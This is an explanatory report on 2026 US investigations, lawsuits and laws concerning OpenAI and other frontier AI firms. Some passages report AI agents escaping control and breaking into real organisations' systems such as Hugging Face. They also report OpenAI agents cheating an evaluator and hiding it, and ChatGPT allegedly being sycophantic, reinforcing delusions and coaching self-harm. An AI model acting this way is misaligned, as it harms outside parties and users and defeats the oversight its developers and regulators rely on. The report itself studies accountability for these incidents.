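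Less is known about the SEC's inquiry. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and he returned within days. The SEC reportedly sent a subpoena the next month to find out whether the company had misled investors. A law firm hired by OpenAI later concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. This gives the benign explanation some support, but the firm was not investigating for the SEC. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. A public prospectus might reveal more about both federal matters, because it would normally describe major legal risks.

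### Florida's criminal inquiry

Florida has moved much faster. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on April 9, 2026, according to Fabbro's *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Within two weeks he also opened a criminal inquiry, after prosecutors read ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

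Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally responsible for it. Attorney General James Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Because ChatGPT isn't a person, prosecutors have to build a case against the company. Florida judges tell juries that someone who helps with a crime is guilty of it only if they consciously intended it to happen, and it is hard to see which OpenAI employee intended a shooting.

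The subpoena suggests that prosecutors want to know who at OpenAI was responsible for preventing a murder. They asked for the company's policies on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, organisation charts for three dates, and a list of the employees who worked on ChatGPT. If staff had seen the conversations and ignored their own policy, that would be good evidence of negligence, but negligence is not enough to prove that someone aided a murder. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI denies any responsibility and says it shared information with law enforcement on its own initiative.

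Florida filed a civil suit on June 1 while the criminal inquiry was still open, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The civil case looks stronger because Florida doesn't have to prove that anyone intended violence. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored safety warnings, marketed ChatGPT to children and misled the public about its dangers. Florida's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and similar laws gave Texas its leverage over Meta and Google. Florida also named Altman as a defendant, whereas the FTC released Facebook's executives from liability in 2019.

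A dispute over which court should hear the lawsuit took up its first months. By July the case was in federal court, and Florida wanted it returned to state court (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). A federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

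Families of victims have also sued OpenAI, and Florida will probably face similar defences. OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT isn't a product, so it can't be a defective one (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In another filing, a widow disputes that the First Amendment protects OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot had talked with a teenager who later killed himself. The parties settled, so no higher court ruled on the question. The argument that ChatGPT isn't a product matters less to Florida's claim that OpenAI deceived consumers.

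### The 42 states and the eight lawsuits

On June 12, New York subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covers "model sycophancy", the tendency of a chatbot to agree with its users (Goddard, *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details the next day, but none had replied when it published its story (ABC News, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms*, 2026).

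Four months later, on October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and has coached users to hurt themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

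Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it already has protections for children and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. An average is weak evidence about the harm the states allege, which would fall on a small number of vulnerable users.

Nobody has said publicly whether these lawsuits grew out of the June inquiry. The states' case against Meta is probably the best guide to how the inquiry might develop. A group of attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, and 42 of them sued Meta in October 2023. Levy reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state for $18 billion and to strengthen its safety measures for children. The sum is about 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue and more than three times its 2019 penalty. The settlement came 57 months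 after the investigation was announced. At the same pace, the 42 states would sue OpenAI in May 2028 and settle in March 2031.

The states may struggle to repeat that success. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that the eight lawsuits are a much smaller effort than the Meta litigation. But ChatGPT generates its own answers, so Section 230 probably protects OpenAI less than it protected Meta.

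### The FTC's second investigation

Like the European Commission, the FTC is investigating the escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Deutscher's *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (2026) reported the investigation at the end of September. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14.

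According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand is more than 50 pages long, and the FTC reportedly plans to make top executives testify. That would go further than the Facebook investigation, in which the majority cited no deposition of Mark Zuckerberg. Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

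Consumer protection law is poorly suited to this investigation. The victims of the break-ins were organisations, and most were not customers of the company whose agent attacked them. To show deception, the FTC would have to prove that OpenAI or Anthropic misled customers in a way that mattered to them. This may be why it asked for marketing materials as well as records of security incidents. If the companies made only vague promises about safety, the FTC could have a weak case even if it found serious failures.

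Fines would be difficult to obtain too, as they usually are for a first violation. The law on children's online privacy is an exception. It allows penalties of over $50,000 per violation, and Florida alleges that OpenAI has broken it by collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

### Which duties are binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days.

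SB 53 may not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Three of its four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or at least $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. It may apply because the agents at OpenAI cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. But the law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and a company's lawyers could argue that the exception applies.

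Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Stan put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in June 2026. If a company could gain $50 million by releasing a model a month early, it would profit from skipping a required safeguard even if it were certain to be caught, unless the state could count at least 50 violations. The law may work better through publicity than through fines, because a developer that ignores its own published framework is an easy target for reporters and private lawyers.

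No penalty under California's SB 53 is publicly known. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, and California has not announced a case. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027.

Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit might make states more cautious about enforcing their laws. The order also asked officials to draft a federal law to replace the state ones, with an exception for child safety. The lawsuits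 over ChatGPT and children rest on ordinary consumer protection law, so they would probably survive such a federal law better than SB 53 would.

### What the companies have promised

American companies' other obligations to the public on AI safety are mostly voluntary. In 2023 and 2024, 16 of them made commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a copy. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

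The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company scored zero if it had published no evidence, even if it was keeping its promise, and most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. Companies have the best reason to stay silent about security, so the 17% may be much too low. But Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no way to check, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether a company that published nothing kept its promise.

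The FTC can enforce a company's promise as a matter of deception if the company uses it to mislead customers. This approach worked against Facebook in 2011 because Facebook had made specific claims about who could see users' data. The White House commitments would be much harder to enforce this way. In one of them, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is difficult to imagine what would prove that false.

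The newest promises are more specific. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. It will be fairly easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, which is an improvement on 2023. But the commitments are still voluntary, and the public will learn little from an audit that only the company and the White House can read.

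### Evidence that comes from the companies

Investigators know about the 2026 incidents largely because the companies disclosed them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems.

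An outside investigator would have had little chance of finding these four incidents. If each was in a single transcript, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 3% chance of seeing any of them. An agency therefore needs the company to search its own records thoroughly and report what it finds.

Florida's request for an injunction relied on OpenAI's own accounts of its incidents and on a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands more. Most of those examined so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, according to Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026). If states and the FTC use voluntary disclosures against the companies that make them, other companies may look less hard for incidents or say less about them. A legal duty to report would reduce this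 problem, because companies would then also take a risk by staying silent. SB 53 is a start, but it defines incidents narrowly.

Employees are the other main source of information. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who assess or manage safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It does not clearly protect someone who reports to an outside testing organisation. In 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employment agreements, which they said discouraged staff from contacting regulators. No SEC action over the agreements is publicly known.

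The gap became important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the complaint concerned how he had communicated with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

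The two accounts are hard to judge without seeing what the researchers told METR. A company can have good reasons to restrict information about its models, especially when a leak could help someone misuse them. But the three also said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, investigators could lose witnesses even if OpenAI acted within its rights.

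### Do agencies have the staff?

These investigations need people who can read the technical evidence. If the FTC wanted to review 20,000 incidents and each took an hour, the reading would occupy ten people, a seventh of its privacy staff, for a year. Someone would then have to explain whether a competent developer should have foreseen an agent's escape, and many of the people who could explain that are employed by the companies.

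The FTC reportedly plans to send demands to other AI organisations later, which might give it technical evidence from people who don't work for OpenAI or Anthropic. The 42 states can share experts. The eight states that sued separately will duplicate a lot of work, but OpenAI has to defend itself in eight courts at once, which also raises its costs and may make a settlement more attractive.

A shortage of staff doesn't fully explain the pace of investigations. ABC News reports that on the day OpenAI received the states' subpoena, the Trump administration told Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two of its models for national security reasons. This was not a sanction for breaking a law, but it shows that the government can restrict a frontier company quickly when it wants to and believes it has the authority.

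### Lobbying and political control

The FTC's 2023 investigation of OpenAI came under unusually open political pressure. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for a review of all FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". That December the FTC cited the plan when it cancelled its consent order against Rytr, a small company whose AI tool could write fake product reviews. Nobody has said publicly how the review affected the OpenAI investigation. If the FTC did drop the case, a lawful change of priorities would explain the decision at least as well as weak evidence would.

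AI companies now also spend heavily on politics. OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. The larger sums go to elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee that supports Trump. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also helped fund Leading the Future, which started in 2025 with over $100 million and favors a single federal approach over varying state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

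The FTC decided to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic together, even though the two companies' money went to opposite sides of the debate over regulation. This counts against the simplest version of capture, in which OpenAI's donors bought it protection from federal agencies. If the FTC finds similar conduct at both companies, a stronger test will be whether it treats one more leniently.

Party loyalty doesn't explain the state cases either. Trump favours rapid AI development, but Florida's attorney general and seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans.

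### The timing of the probes

Many of these investigations began soon after a news event, as the theory of focusing events predicts. California opened its investigation of Grok in January 2026, within weeks of reports that people were using it to create sexual images of women and children. Two days later, the state sent xAI a letter demanding that the company stop. The FTC's second investigation followed the summer's disclosures.

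The 42 states' subpoena arrived days after OpenAI filed for its stock market listing. The states had probably begun work on it before the filing, because 42 offices can't easily organise a subpoena in a week. They may still have chosen the timing deliberately, since a company about to sell shares has good reason to settle an investigation.

Elections are another possible motive. The eight states sued about three weeks before the midterms, and six of them had their attorney general's office on the ballot. Six is close to the number expected by chance, which is about five, because 30 of the 50 states were electing attorneys general that year.

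Public interest in OpenAI has grown since 2023, so fading attention is a poor explanation for the FTC's silence since then. The more relevant danger may be that each new incident pulls staff away from the last one, as happened at the SEC during the backdating scandal.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, bypassed the agencies and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models.

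The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court prohibit unlawful or unfair business practices. They challenge practices that include building self-improving AI and superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, and cite the companies' own leaders as evidence of the danger. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

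The nonprofits first have to show that they have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part may succeed. They will have a harder time persuading one state judge to halt an industry over harms that have mostly not happened yet. Even a complete victory would bring no damages or fines, because private plaintiffs under this law can get only court orders and the return of money.

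Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI responded to Florida and the eight states that rules should cover the whole industry and "not just one company". It can't make that objection as easily to the nonprofits, because they have sued five companies at once.

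Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an outsider can warn a frontier laboratory but "cannot stop anything". That is slightly too strong, since a judge could grant Florida's request for an injunction, or the nonprofits'. So far, though, the only known halt in training to come up in the litigation was voluntary. OpenAI told reporters after Florida's filing that it had paused training its most capable models. By its account, the pause began on September 20, eight days before Florida's request became public, and ended on October 1. Legal pressure may have contributed to the pause, but Florida's request did not cause it.

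### Is it too early to call these investigations unfinished?

These six investigations arguably provide almost no evidence yet about accountability. Four of them began in 2026, and the oldest of those four has been open for 11 months. Together the six have lasted about 104 months, if all are still open. The SEC's records suggest that a quarter of investigations lead to charges and that the average investigation takes three years, which would mean one set of charges for every 144 months of investigation. So even if agencies treat AI companies exactly as the SEC treated other companies, there is about a 49% chance that none of the six would have led to charges by now.

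Several of the newer investigations have also moved quickly. Florida sued less than two months after announcing its investigation. The decision to sue suggests that the states want more than publicity, which they could have got from a subpoena without the expense of a lawsuit or the risk that a judge would dismiss it.

The argument is much weaker for the two older federal investigations of OpenAI, by the FTC and the SEC. After three years or more, the public could reasonably expect to know whether they are still open. Publishing one sentence when a case closes would take an agency little effort and would be fairer to OpenAI, which may have done nothing wrong.

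The usual pace may also be too slow for this industry. The version of ChatGPT that the FTC asked about in 2023 is long out of date, and an order about it might do little for people who use AI in 2027. A settlement with the states in 2031 would concern today's products, which will be obsolete by then, and probably within a year. Meta's settlement came after a similar wait, but Instagram in 2026 was still recognisably the product that the states had begun investigating in 2021.
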